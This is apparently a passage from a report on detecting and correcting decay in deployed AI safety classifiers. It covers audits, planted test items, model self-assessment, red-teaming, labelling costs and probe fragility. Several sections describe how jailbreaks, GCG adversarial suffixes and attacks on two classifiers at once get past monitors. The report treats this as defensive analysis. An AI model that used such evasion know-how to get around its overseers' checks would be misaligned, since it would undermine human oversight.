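Two of the monitors track two quantities each, so there are seven limits, and passing any of them triggers an update. The team chose this rule because the monitors detect different failures, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, about 7% of batches would trigger an unnecessary update.

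The safety monitors detected risks that measuring global drift alone missed. Updating the classifier on its hardest examples raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same collection. On DynaHate, a separate collection that people wrote while testing against a model to expose its weaknesses, the share rose from 71.1% to 85.2%. These gains show the value of the update more than that of the alarm, because a company that made the same update on a fixed date would have gained as much. The DynaHate test also switched from one dataset to another, a more abrupt change than most on a live service.

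For rare harms, the argument made by Xin and colleagues is a better guide than their system. The monitor closest to real decay, false-negative risk, was calculated from true labels in their experiments. For live use, they suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, which bring their own errors. The monitor also depends on harm being common, because it measures missed toxic comments as a share of all comments. On DynaHate, catching 14.2 percentage points more of the toxic comments cut that share by 7.8 points, which implies that about 55% of the test comments were toxic. If only one comment in 100,000 were toxic, the same improvement would cut the share by 1.4 in a million.

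### Random audits

An audit of randomly chosen conversations is as likely to include an attack the classifier scored low as one it scored high, because every conversation has the same chance of selection. Reviewers label the sample, and the company compares their labels with the classifier's decisions. The resulting estimate of the miss rate is unbiased if the reviewers' labels are correct.

The trouble is the size of the sample. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a random million conversations contain about 10 harmful ones, and chance could easily make that 6 or 14. Suppose the audit finds that the classifier caught all of them. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of finding no misses among n harmful items is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible,

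m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Random conversations read | Harmful items expected | Highest plausible miss rate if the audit finds no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 26% |
| 10 million | 100 | 3% |
| 30 million | 300 | 1% |

An audit of a million conversations can find no misses even if the classifier misses a quarter of all harmful items. Reading 10 million conversations, at a minute each, would take more than 80 people working full-time for a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 20%, an audit needs about 75 harmful items from before the rise and 75 from after it, which means reading about 15 million conversations in all.

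Readers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 10 million conversations will produce about 10,000 false reports of harm and 100 true ones. Somebody has to recheck every apparent miss before the company can use the estimate.

Random sampling works much better for more common harms. If one conversation in 1,000 breaks a rule about spam, a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains about 100 violations. A company can reasonably use random audits for common harms and look for another method for weapons and other rare, severe harms.

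A random sample also covers only the conversations the company can read. Some business customers have agreements that the AI company will keep none of their data. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Anthropic released a public test version of a tool for such customers in November 2026. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Without such a tool, a company could audit its consumer chatbot carefully and learn nothing about classifier decay in its largest accounts' traffic.

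### Audits weighted by score

Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Gradual drift tends to appear there first, as it did in the Android malware experiments with Drebin.

The service in the earlier example handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. Suppose that at launch the classifier misses five of those 100, and that four of the five are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. The company can read 10,000 conversations a day, drawn at random either from everything the classifier let through or only from that top band. The table shows how many misses it should expect to find in 30 days with each approach.

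| Situation | Misses per day | Of these, in the top band | Found by random reading | Found by reading the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5 | 4 | 0.15 | 12 |
| After gradual drift | 20 | 16 | 0.6 | 48 |
| After a new jailbreak that scores very low | 20 | 4 | 0.6 | 12 |

Reading the band works very well when drift is gradual. The number of misses found rises from 12 to 48 in a month, too large a rise to be chance, while random reading would probably find one miss or none. But if a new jailbreak adds 15 misses a day that all score very low, none of them fall in the band. The audit still finds 12 misses a month and the classifier appears stable, although four times as many harmful conversations are getting through.

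The standard precaution is to read some low-scoring conversations too, and to correct for the uneven sampling. If a conversation had probability p of being selected for the audit, a miss found in it counts as 1/p misses in the estimate. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be very unstable. Suppose the company reads an extra 2,000 conversations a day from the 9.89 million below the band, so that each represents 4,945 conversations. With 16 misses a day among the 9.89 million, the audit would find one about every ten months, and that day's estimate would jump by nearly 5,000.

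An audit is more useful when the company weights it by something other than the classifier's own score. The company can favour accounts with earlier violations, conversations on dangerous topics, or conversations that another model flags as suspicious. An attacker who has learned to lower one classifier's score may not have changed any of these.

### Planted test items

A company can send its own harmful conversations through the live system instead of searching for real ones. Staff already know the right answers, so labeling costs almost nothing. If the classifier catches 300 out of 300 planted prompts drawn at random from a large set, the company can be fairly confident that it misses less than about 1% of prompts like those in the set.

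Planted items also test the connections around the classifier, which offline tests on stored examples leave out. They would expose a fault that the shift-detection paper describes in monitors that are reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. If the limit on output length is too low, the model uses it up on reasoning and returns nothing, and the software may record the empty reply as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. For half of its replies to be valid, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with attack text attached. An engineer who tested a limit of 80 tokens with harmless prompts could conclude that the monitor worked when it was failing on most of the attacks.

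Like re-run jailbreaks, planted items measure the miss rate only on attacks that someone has already thought of. The company should replace the planted items regularly, vary their wording, and keep them out of its training sets and its estimates of real misuse.

### A stronger second reader

A slower and more capable model can check what the live classifier let through. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a review, which Anthropic ran after finding that a classifier had not been running on some traffic. Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message from the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62, along with 30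 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

No team of people could have read all that traffic, but the model reduced it to a set that staff could read in a few days. Reading only what such a model flags, however, measures just its false alarms. To estimate its misses, someone has to test it on planted items or read a random sample of what it passed. If misses are rare, that sample has to be large, as in any random audit.

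The cost depends heavily on how much the model has to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. METR used AI to work through about 1,300 agent transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments from the agents' message board, and spent roughly $400,000 on computing. At the end, its staff were still not sure that the AI's account of the evidence was true. Ordinary chats are far shorter, so each would cost much less to check, but the same doubt about reliability applies.

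A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the classifier. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tested this with GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to append to a prompt. The attack got 49 harmful prompts past a classifier based on DeBERTa. Two classifiers it had not targeted, Llama Guard and Text-Moderation, flagged 37 and 46 of them. GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model, flagged 83.7% of a set of 49 adversarial prompts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones.

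These figures are for an attacker who doesn't know about the second model. When the experimenter gave an attack full access to two related classifiers and had it target both, it got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. A company should therefore reveal as little as possible about its second model, and especially should not let a block or an error message show which model flagged the request. Checking after the fact helps because it gives the attacker no immediate response to learn from.

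### Asking the model about its own conversation

Running a second model over every conversation takes a lot of computation, partly because the model has to process each one from the beginning. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires less, which Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies to a user, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may have been harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The calculations from the conversation are still in memory, so the only extra work is processing the instruction and generating a few tokens of output.

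On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was a prompted language model, so these percentages measure agreement between two AI systems and leave out any harm that both missed. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a 1% false alarm rate could mean about 100,000 false alarms daily. That is far too many for people to read, so much depends on how well the priority score ranks the flagged conversations.

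O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that self-assessment relies on a model that may just have been fooled. A small separate classifier understands less, but it is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. If a jailbreak has led Claude to treat a request as legitimate research, Claude may give the same explanation when asked to assess the conversation. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't override.

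The objection is serious, but it doesn't apply equally to all misuse. A model may comply with a request because each step looks innocent on its own, then detect the pattern when it reviews the whole conversation. Assessing a conversation is also a different task from answering, so a trick that works on one may not work on the other. Anthropic has some evidence for this. Self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified, so it catches at least some of what the separate classifiers miss.

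The 78% can't test O'Shei's objection, because it combines conversations in which Claude refused with those in which it complied. A refusal usually means that the model had already detected the harm, so flagging it afterwards is easy. The share flagged among only the harmful conversations in which Claude complied would test the objection. Since each assessment records whether Claude refused, Anthropic could calculate this share from a set of conversations with independent labels.

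A company can track decay by counting the conversations that self-assessment flags but the live classifier passes. If the count grows, the classifier may be getting worse. But a new Claude model also means a new assessor, and Zhang and colleagues expect assessments to improve as the models do. The count could then rise suddenly with no change in the classifier. To tell the two causes apart, the company can have the old and new models assess the same stored conversations before it switches.

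### Reports from outside

Victims, police, other companies and independent researchers sometimes find misuse that no internal system has flagged. Anthropic also has investigators who look for it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations they disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. It also says the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that can carry out such investigations with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. It has also opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws, for researchers who find a way around the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.

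Such cases are few and not typical, but they are useful because somebody found them without relying on the classifier. A company can check whether the classifier flagged each one at the time. If it had flagged 30 out of 40 cases, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a margin of error from about 60% to 86%.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because attempts that the classifier blocked rarely leave a victim to report them. The company can still track the estimate from quarter to quarter if cases keep reaching the company in much the same way. A publicity campaign or a new reporting form could change the estimate even if the classifier stayed the same. Reports also arrive late, sometimes months after the conversation, so a quarter with few reports is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

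### Bug bounties and automated red-teaming

A company can also run a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for jailbreaks that work. They can find methods that the company's own staff would not have thought of, but progress is slow. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports that testers in one bounty on Anthropic's biology classifiers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

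Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and AI can now do much of it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set a goal of developing an internal method that would match or exceed all its bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The company said it was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but it reached the goal in October 2026.

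Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. 智东西, which gives the system's name as Anvil, reports similar results in other areas. In cybersecurity, Anvil got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each. In an information security test, it found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

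It is hard to judge how large the 23 wins are, because in the bounty that 智东西 describes, people found nothing on four of the eight questions, and even a modest jailbreak would win on a question like that. The speed is probably more important for upkeep, since a company can run a two-day test before every update but not a seven-week bounty.

Red-teaming shows that a weakness exists and roughly how much effort it takes to find, but not how many users have found it, so a company can't convert 24 successes into a miss rate. Real attackers may lack the skill or computing power to find the weakness, or may already be using one the automated system hasn't found. Anthropic's threat report describes sophisticated groups that continually test its safeguards, so the company can't assume a weakness will stay undiscovered for long.

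Repeated red-teaming can measure change if the company keeps the effort fixed, for instance at 48 hours and a set number of requests. A rise in successful attacks could still mean that the classifier has weakened or that the attacking system has improved. To separate the two, the company can run last quarter's attacking system against this quarter's classifier, which shows how much the classifier has changed. Running the new attacking system against the old classifier shows how much attacks have improved and gives an early estimate of how much protection the company would lose if it didn't update the classifier.

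## Getting new labels and paying for them

A company needs newly labelled examples to update a classifier, or to check whether a suspicious change in its traffic means the classifier has become less accurate. It usually has plenty of old examples, but some have labels that are wrong because its rules have changed, and others are labelled correctly but no longer resemble what people send. For example, a thousand labelled copies of a jailbreak template that every current model refuses won't help much with this month's attacks.

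Published test results for a working classifier can be well out of date. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the model behind OpenAI's free moderation service, which scores text and images for harassment, self-harm, violence and other harms. OpenAI built the training data in repeated rounds, using real content stripped of identifying details, active learning, expert labelling and synthetic examples. The document dates from June 2026, but its test results are from September 2024, and OpenAI notes that they don't cover newer datasets or models. A developer who wants to know how accurate the service is on current traffic has to collect new labels.

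### What a usable label requires

A reviewer needs the current policy in enough detail to settle borderline cases. For example, OpenAI's moderation policy classes hateful content about a racial or religious group as hate, but hateful content about chess players as harassment. Reviewers who don't know this will put some abuse in the wrong category, and the classifier will learn their mistakes. If the company records the policy version with each label, it can redo only the labels that a rule change affects.

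The reviewer must also be able to recognise the harm. A trained generalist can label most spam, but it takes a biologist to decide whether a laboratory protocol would help someone make a pathogen. Such experts are scarce and expensive, and they are needed for the categories where harmful examples are rarest.

Two reviewers should label some of the same items, because a single reviewer's labels give no sign of how uncertain they are. The usual measure, the share of items on which the two agree, is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose each reads the same 1,000 conversations and marks 20 as harmful, but they have only 10 of those in common. They agree on 980 of the 1,000, or 98%. Yet two people who each marked 20 conversations at random would agree on about 96%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

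κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is about 0.49, which would be a poor basis for training. A senior reviewer can settle the individual disputes, but if many of them turn on the same point, the policy probably needs rewriting.

The company also needs permission to keep the conversation and show it to a reviewer. Some customers refuse, and the law prohibits this for some material.

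### Choosing what to label

A company can label only a tiny part of its traffic. It could label a random sample, the items the classifier is least certain about, the newest items, or only the items the classifier has flagged.

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) tested several ways to keep a detector up to date on a fixed monthly labelling budget. They trained detectors on apps from 2012, tuned the settings on apps from the first half of 2013, and tested on apps from July 2013 to the end of 2018. Each month, a detector selected a set number of new apps for labelling, and the team retrained it with those labels before using it to classify the next month's apps. There were about 4,000 apps a month, a tenth of them malicious, so a budget of 50 labels covered a little over 1% of the apps.

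In most cases, the strongest existing approach was a simple linear classifier that selected the apps it was least certain about for labeling. The table compares it with the team's new method.

| Labels per month | Linear classifier: miss rate | Linear classifier: false alarm rate | New method: miss rate | New method: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 0.61% | 15.2% | 0.52% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 0.68% | 13.7% | 0.44% |
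| 200 | 14.1% | 0.86% | 9.4% | 0.48% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 0.90% | 7.8% | 0.50% |

A classifier that was never updated missed an average of 38% of malware over the seven years. With the linear classifier, the first 50 labels a month produced most of the improvement, and another 350 a month reduced misses by only four percentage points.

The new method trains a neural network to place apps from the same malware family close together and to keep all malicious apps well away from harmless ones. It compares each new app with its nearest neighbours among the labelled apps. If those neighbours have conflicting labels, the app gets a high uncertainty score and goes to an analyst. The team found that the method succeeded partly because it selected apps for labelling from the malware family that caused the most misses, which the older method did not do.

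Chen and colleagues report that their method cuts labelling work by a factor of eight, because it reached an F1 score of about 89% with 50 labels a month, while older methods needed 400. Counting only misses, the reduction is two to four times. The linear classifier missed 12.9% with 400 labels, and the new method needed between 100 and 200 to match that. The new method also raised fewer false alarms, so neither comparison is quite fair. Part of its advantage may come from how the team retrained the detectors each month. They continued training the new one from its existing state, which gives recent labels more influence, but rebuilt the older ones from scratch.

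The same number of labels helped much less on newer apps. In a second test, which ran from July 2020 to the end of 2021, the linear classifier still missed 40% of malware with 200 labels a month. The new method missed 28%, whether it had 50 labels a month or 200. A company therefore can't expect to match someone else's accuracy by using the same label budget.

In the team's tests, labelling the apps the classifier was least certain about worked better than labelling the least familiar ones. To pick unfamiliar apps, the team used an earlier method that measures how far an app lies from every known malware family. With 200 labels a month and the same type of linear classifier, this method missed 21.7% of malware, compared with 14.1% when the classifier picked the apps it was least certain about. Many unfamiliar apps are harmless apps of a new kind, and labelling them uses up the monthly labels.

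Labelling the newest items makes sense only when combined with another filter. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a company that labelled the latest 200 conversations every month would expect to find a harmful one about every 40 years. Random selection also finds few harmful examples for training. It is still worth some of the budget, because a company that labels only uncertain items may improve its classifier without being able to tell by how much.

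Selecting examples by uncertainty also misses some errors, because a classifier can be confident and wrong. When the team trained a standard version of their network on two malware families and tested it on a third, it placed about half of the new family's apps in or near the harmless group. Their own design reduced this problem, but an attacker who imitates ordinary requests is trying to cause the same error.

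### How labelling only flags hides misses

The cheapest labels are the ones reviewers produce anyway when they check what the classifier has flagged. Banks have worked this way for years. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the routine at a payment company. The classifier ranks the day's transactions by risk, and investigators take those at the top, phone the cardholders and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. Cardholders later dispute some of the other payments. After a set number of days, the company labels every remaining payment as genuine and adds it to the training data, including any fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder missed.

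The same rule would do serious damage at the AI service in the earlier example, where the decayed classifier catches 80 of the 100 harmful conversations each day and misses 20. If the company labels only flagged conversations and treats the rest as harmless, a month's records show 2,400 harmful conversations, all of them caught, so the measured miss rate is zero. The 600 that the classifier missed enter the training data labeled "harmless". If a new jailbreak accounts for 450 of those, the next version of the classifier trains on 450 examples of that jailbreak labeled as harmless.

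Leaving out the unflagged conversations avoids the false labels, but a classifier trained only on flagged ones learns to tell harmful items from suspicious-looking harmless ones. It may do badly on ordinary traffic, which it has hardly seen. Statisticians often correct such a biased sample by giving more weight to the items that most resemble the whole population. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on investigators' labels and found it ineffective. Weighting also can't supply examples of an attack that the classifier has never flagged.

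The obvious remedy is to have reviewers read some unflagged items, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected fraud investigators to ignore such requests. Investigators are supposed to stop as much fraud as possible, and each probably genuine payment they check to improve the classifier leaves a riskier one unchecked. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless describes a fraud system that uses active learning. An AI company would do well to set aside separate hours for this work, so that reviewers don't have to choose between urgent cases and items that would help train the classifier.

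### Labels that arrive late

Investigators label a few payments within a day, but most labels take about a month. The quick ones are current and biased, and the slow ones are complete and possibly out of date. If a company mixes them, the slow labels swamp the quick ones by sheer number. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on each kind and averaged their outputs:

P(fraud) = α × P_quick + (1 − α) × P_slow,

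with α set to 0.5. Because only the very highest scores lead to an alert, a payment generally needs a high score from both classifiers. The team tested this on more than 75 million online card payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent, and found it particularly effective.

An AI company could copy the design, using reviewers' verdicts as the quick labels and reports from victims, police and investigators as the slow ones. Cardholders read their monthly statements, so a month without a dispute is fair evidence that a payment was genuine. But an AI company would have almost no evidence that a conversation was harmless just because nobody complained within a month, since someone whose computer was hacked rarely knows that the attacker used a chatbot, let alone which one.

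Delays can also be much longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait for labels in consumer lending at 12 to 36 months, because a lender can't be sure a loan was sound until the borrower has repaid it. Reports of serious AI misuse may take just as long.

Incomplete labels make recent months look better than they were. If 60% of reports about a month have arrived within 90 days in the past, a month with 30 reports after 90 days will probably end up with about 50. The company should make this adjustment before comparing recent months with older ones. The adjustment assumes that reports keep arriving at the same pace.

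### Labels that change

Some labels that look final later turn out to be wrong. Malware researchers usually take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of antivirus products. The products often disagree, and their verdicts on a new app can take about a year to settle. Researchers must also decide how many products have to flag an app before they count it as malware. Pendlebury and colleagues required at least four, and counted an app as harmless only if none flagged it. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the archive they used. Chen and colleagues required more than 15 for their newer apps, so an app flagged by ten products would count as malware in the first study and be left out of the second.

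Leaving out ambiguous items is reasonable in research, but it makes a test easier than real use, where a classifier also has to score the ambiguous 13%. Chen and colleagues' results have a related weakness because no analyst took part in their test. Whenever the detector selected an item for labeling, the team supplied VirusTotal's later verdict. A real analyst would have had to decide within the month, before the verdict settled, and would sometimes have been wrong.

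A safety team can avoid some relabeling by storing each reviewer's original vote, with its date and reasons, instead of only the final label. If the company later decides that two out of three reviewers are enough to call an item harmful, it can recalculate the labels without paying anyone to reread the conversations. The team should also have someone relabel a sample of old conversations from time to time, under the policy that applied when they were first labeled. If many of the labels change, the originals were unreliable, and some of the classifier's apparent decay may just be label noise.

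### What reviewers' time costs

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 conversations a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Reading them all takes 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If each person works five days a week and the service runs all seven, the company needs about 88 people, plus more to cover holidays and limits on how long anyone should read distressing material. A random 2% sample is 200 conversations a day, which take 10 hours to read. At an assumed $50 an hour, reading everything costs about $9.1 million a year and reading the sample about $180,000.

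The cost of a useful label varies far more than you would guess from these totals. The next table uses the same service after its classifier has decayed. The classifier now misses 20 harmful conversations a day, and 16 of them are among the 100,000 highest-scoring conversations it didn't flag.

| Where reviewers look | Conversations read to find one harmful one | Hours | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
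| Flagged conversations | 126 | 6.3 | $315 |
| The 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations | 6,250 | 313 | $15,600 |
| All unflagged conversations | 500,000 | 25,000 | $1.25 million |

A manager who judges a labelling team by cost per harmful example will have it read only flagged content, where every harmful example is one the classifier already catches. Harmful examples that the classifier misses cost about 50 times as much to find, even in the best place to look. That is a strong reason to get them in other ways, such as from red-teaming and outside reports.

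Malware analysis is slower. Miller and colleagues, quoted by Pendlebury and colleagues, estimated that an average company can label 80 objects a day by hand. At that speed, the 200 labels a month in Chen and colleagues' test would take two and a half days. The form of active learning that needed the fewest labels in Pendlebury and colleagues' test used 709 over two years, which would take nine days. Labelling all 71,988 of their test apps would take 900 working days, nearly twice the number in those two years. An average company could therefore easily label a selection of apps, but not all of them.

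### Labels from language models

A language model can read the policy and a conversation and return a label within seconds. If a conversation is 2,000 tokens long and the model costs $0.50 per million tokens, a label costs a tenth of a cent, compared with $2.50 for three minutes of a reviewer's time. Labeling the 500,000 unflagged conversations that contain one miss would cost $500 with the model and $1.25 million with reviewers.

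The false alarm rate affects the bill much more than the model's price does, because people still have to check what the model marks as harmful. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless conversations, they have 5,000 false alarms to read, at a cost of $12,500, compared with 500 and $1,250 if it wrongly marks 0.1%.

A more serious problem arises when the labelling model and the classifier make the same mistakes. Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations, of which the classifier misses 20 and the labelling model misses 10, so the model finds 90. If the model's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, those 90 include 18 that the classifier missed, and the company correctly estimates a miss rate of 20%. But if all 10 of the model's errors are among the classifier's 20, the 90 include only 10 that the classifier missed, and the estimate falls to 11%. The model is equally accurate in both cases,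 so the company can't detect the problem by measuring the model's overall accuracy. A company like Anthropic faces this risk because its classifiers are versions of the same Claude models it would naturally use for labelling.

At the extreme, a classifier labels its own training data. This worked well on slowly changing jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues also mention DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updated itself this way, but later research found that it quickly became less accurate because it was training on its own errors.

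A company can test for shared errors by having experts label a sample of conversations that both the classifier and the labelling model passed, ideally from red-teaming exercises, where harm is common. It can also use a smaller set of expert labels to correct the model's estimate of the share of conversations that are harmful. Suppose the model labels 100,000 flagged conversations and marks 0.9% as harmful. Experts then read a random 2,000 of them and find 8 that the model wrongly marked harmful and 4 it wrongly marked harmless. The model therefore overcounted by 4 in 2,000, or 0.2 percentage points, and the corrected share is 0.7%. Estimates corrected this way are right on average, however poor the model is.

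In this example, though, the model's labels add hardly any precision. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.19 from the experts' 2,000 labels alone. The model made 12 errors in the sample, which contained only about 14 harmful conversations. If it had made 3 errors, the standard error would fall to 0.09, the same as if experts had read about 9,000 conversations. Language models therefore save a lot of expert time only when their errors are much rarer than the harm. Expert labels also remain valuable for training, as OpenAI's results with gpt-oss-safeguard showed.

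Synthetic data is another cheap source of labels, because a company that writes its own examples already knows how to label them. OpenAI found that an earlier version of its moderation classifier tended to treat any negative sentence about certain groups as hateful. The company wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the blank with either a demographic group, which made a hateful example, or a phrase such as "black blanket", which made a harmless one. Adding 69,000 such sentences raised the classifier's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The method suits known weaknesses like this one, because someone has to understand the error before writing a template for it.

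### When a company can't keep or read the data

Anthropic at first required business customers to let it store their conversations if they wanted to use its most capable models. It dropped the requirement in September 2026 after customers objected, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026.

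Anthropic's replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the tool that monitors conversations inside the customer's own cloud. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the customer encrypts the conversations with its own keys, and that only automated systems may examine them on the provider's side. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read them, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. When the system detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a report, called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team collects the report and investigates.

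This moves much of the labelling work to the customer, which also pays for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts. The customer's security team may be better able than Anthropic to judge whether an employee had permission to scan a network. But Anthropic doesn't see the verdict unless the customer shares it, and can't relabel those conversations when its policy changes.

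Over time, more of the training data will come from people and companies that allow storage. If a new attack appears only in corporate coding accounts, Anthropic will have to recreate it in its own tests or hear about it from a customer. Customers could report how many Safety Cases they confirmed and how many they dismissed without revealing any content, which would let Anthropic estimate precision but not the number of misses.

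Images of child sexual abuse are subject to much stricter limits. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that possessing them is a crime in most countries, and that every viewing harms the children again. A company can't collect such images freely, hand them to contractors or keep a private archive for the next test. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier that detects these images. A model card describes how a model was built and tested. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on images from past cases, under controlled access, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material.

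OpenAI offers its classifier free to organisations that it approves, but people still have to review what it flags. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), each organisation must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. Better precision reduces that work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A team that spent 500 hours a day reviewing flags would then need 260. At fal, a company that tested the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images.

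Those figures don't include the miss rate, which OpenAI could measure only on images with known labels. On those, the classifier caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test, so it missed abuse of Black children two and a half to four times as often. Reviewers who checked only flagged images would never have found this. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement, but they point out that OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data. If the cause is a shortage of suitable training images, OpenAI can't just pay for more labels, as it could with spam. It would need NCMEC or a similar body to supply the images.

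## Re-testing when the company changes its model, product or policy

A classifier can suddenly become less accurate even if attackers do nothing new. The company may replace the language model that a probe reads, attach an old classifier to a new product, start selling in another country or rewrite its rules. The company knows about these changes in advance, unlike most new jailbreaks, so it can re-test the classifier before they reach users.

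### Why probes are cheap and tied to one model

A company that uses a second language model as a classifier pays for it on every request. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, estimates that filtering prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the running cost.

A probe avoids nearly all of this by reusing the main model's activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer, a simple probe calculates

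score = w · h + b,

where w holds one learned weight for each activation and b is a constant. On prompts about biological weapons, the best probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, at an extra cost of perhaps 0.1%. (Anthropic keeps the true costs confidential.) Retraining only the main model's last layer cost about 4% and worked about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of its size. The team did not have anyone attack the probes directly, which could have made them look worse. Anthropic nevertheless went on to use probes in a later system, Constitutional Classifiers++.

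A probe's weights w only make sense for the model that produced the activations h. A classifier that reads text will run behind any model, although a new model may write replies unlike those the classifier was trained on. A probe won't run if the new model has a different number of activations per layer. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, excluded the step from Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 from their tests for this reason. If the number stays the same, the old probe keeps producing scores without an error message, even if training has changed what the activations represent.

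Fitting a new probe takes fairly little work. The labels describe the prompts rather than the model, so the company can run its old labelled prompts through the new model and learn new weights. Testing whether the new probe works as well as the old one takes more work, especially against people who are trying to evade it.

### A reported collapse after a one-degree shift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that tiny changes inside a model can ruin a classifier that relies on it. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxic news comments from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. They used two small Qwen models and 10,000 comments, half of them toxic.

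Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and guessing gives 50%. With P harmful and N harmless items,

ROC-AUC = (number of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful item scores higher) / (P × N).

The team then changed the embeddings of the test comments but not the classifier. A change of size σ = 0.02, which they describe as a turn of about one degree, cut ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. A company monitoring average confidence could easily miss such a failure.

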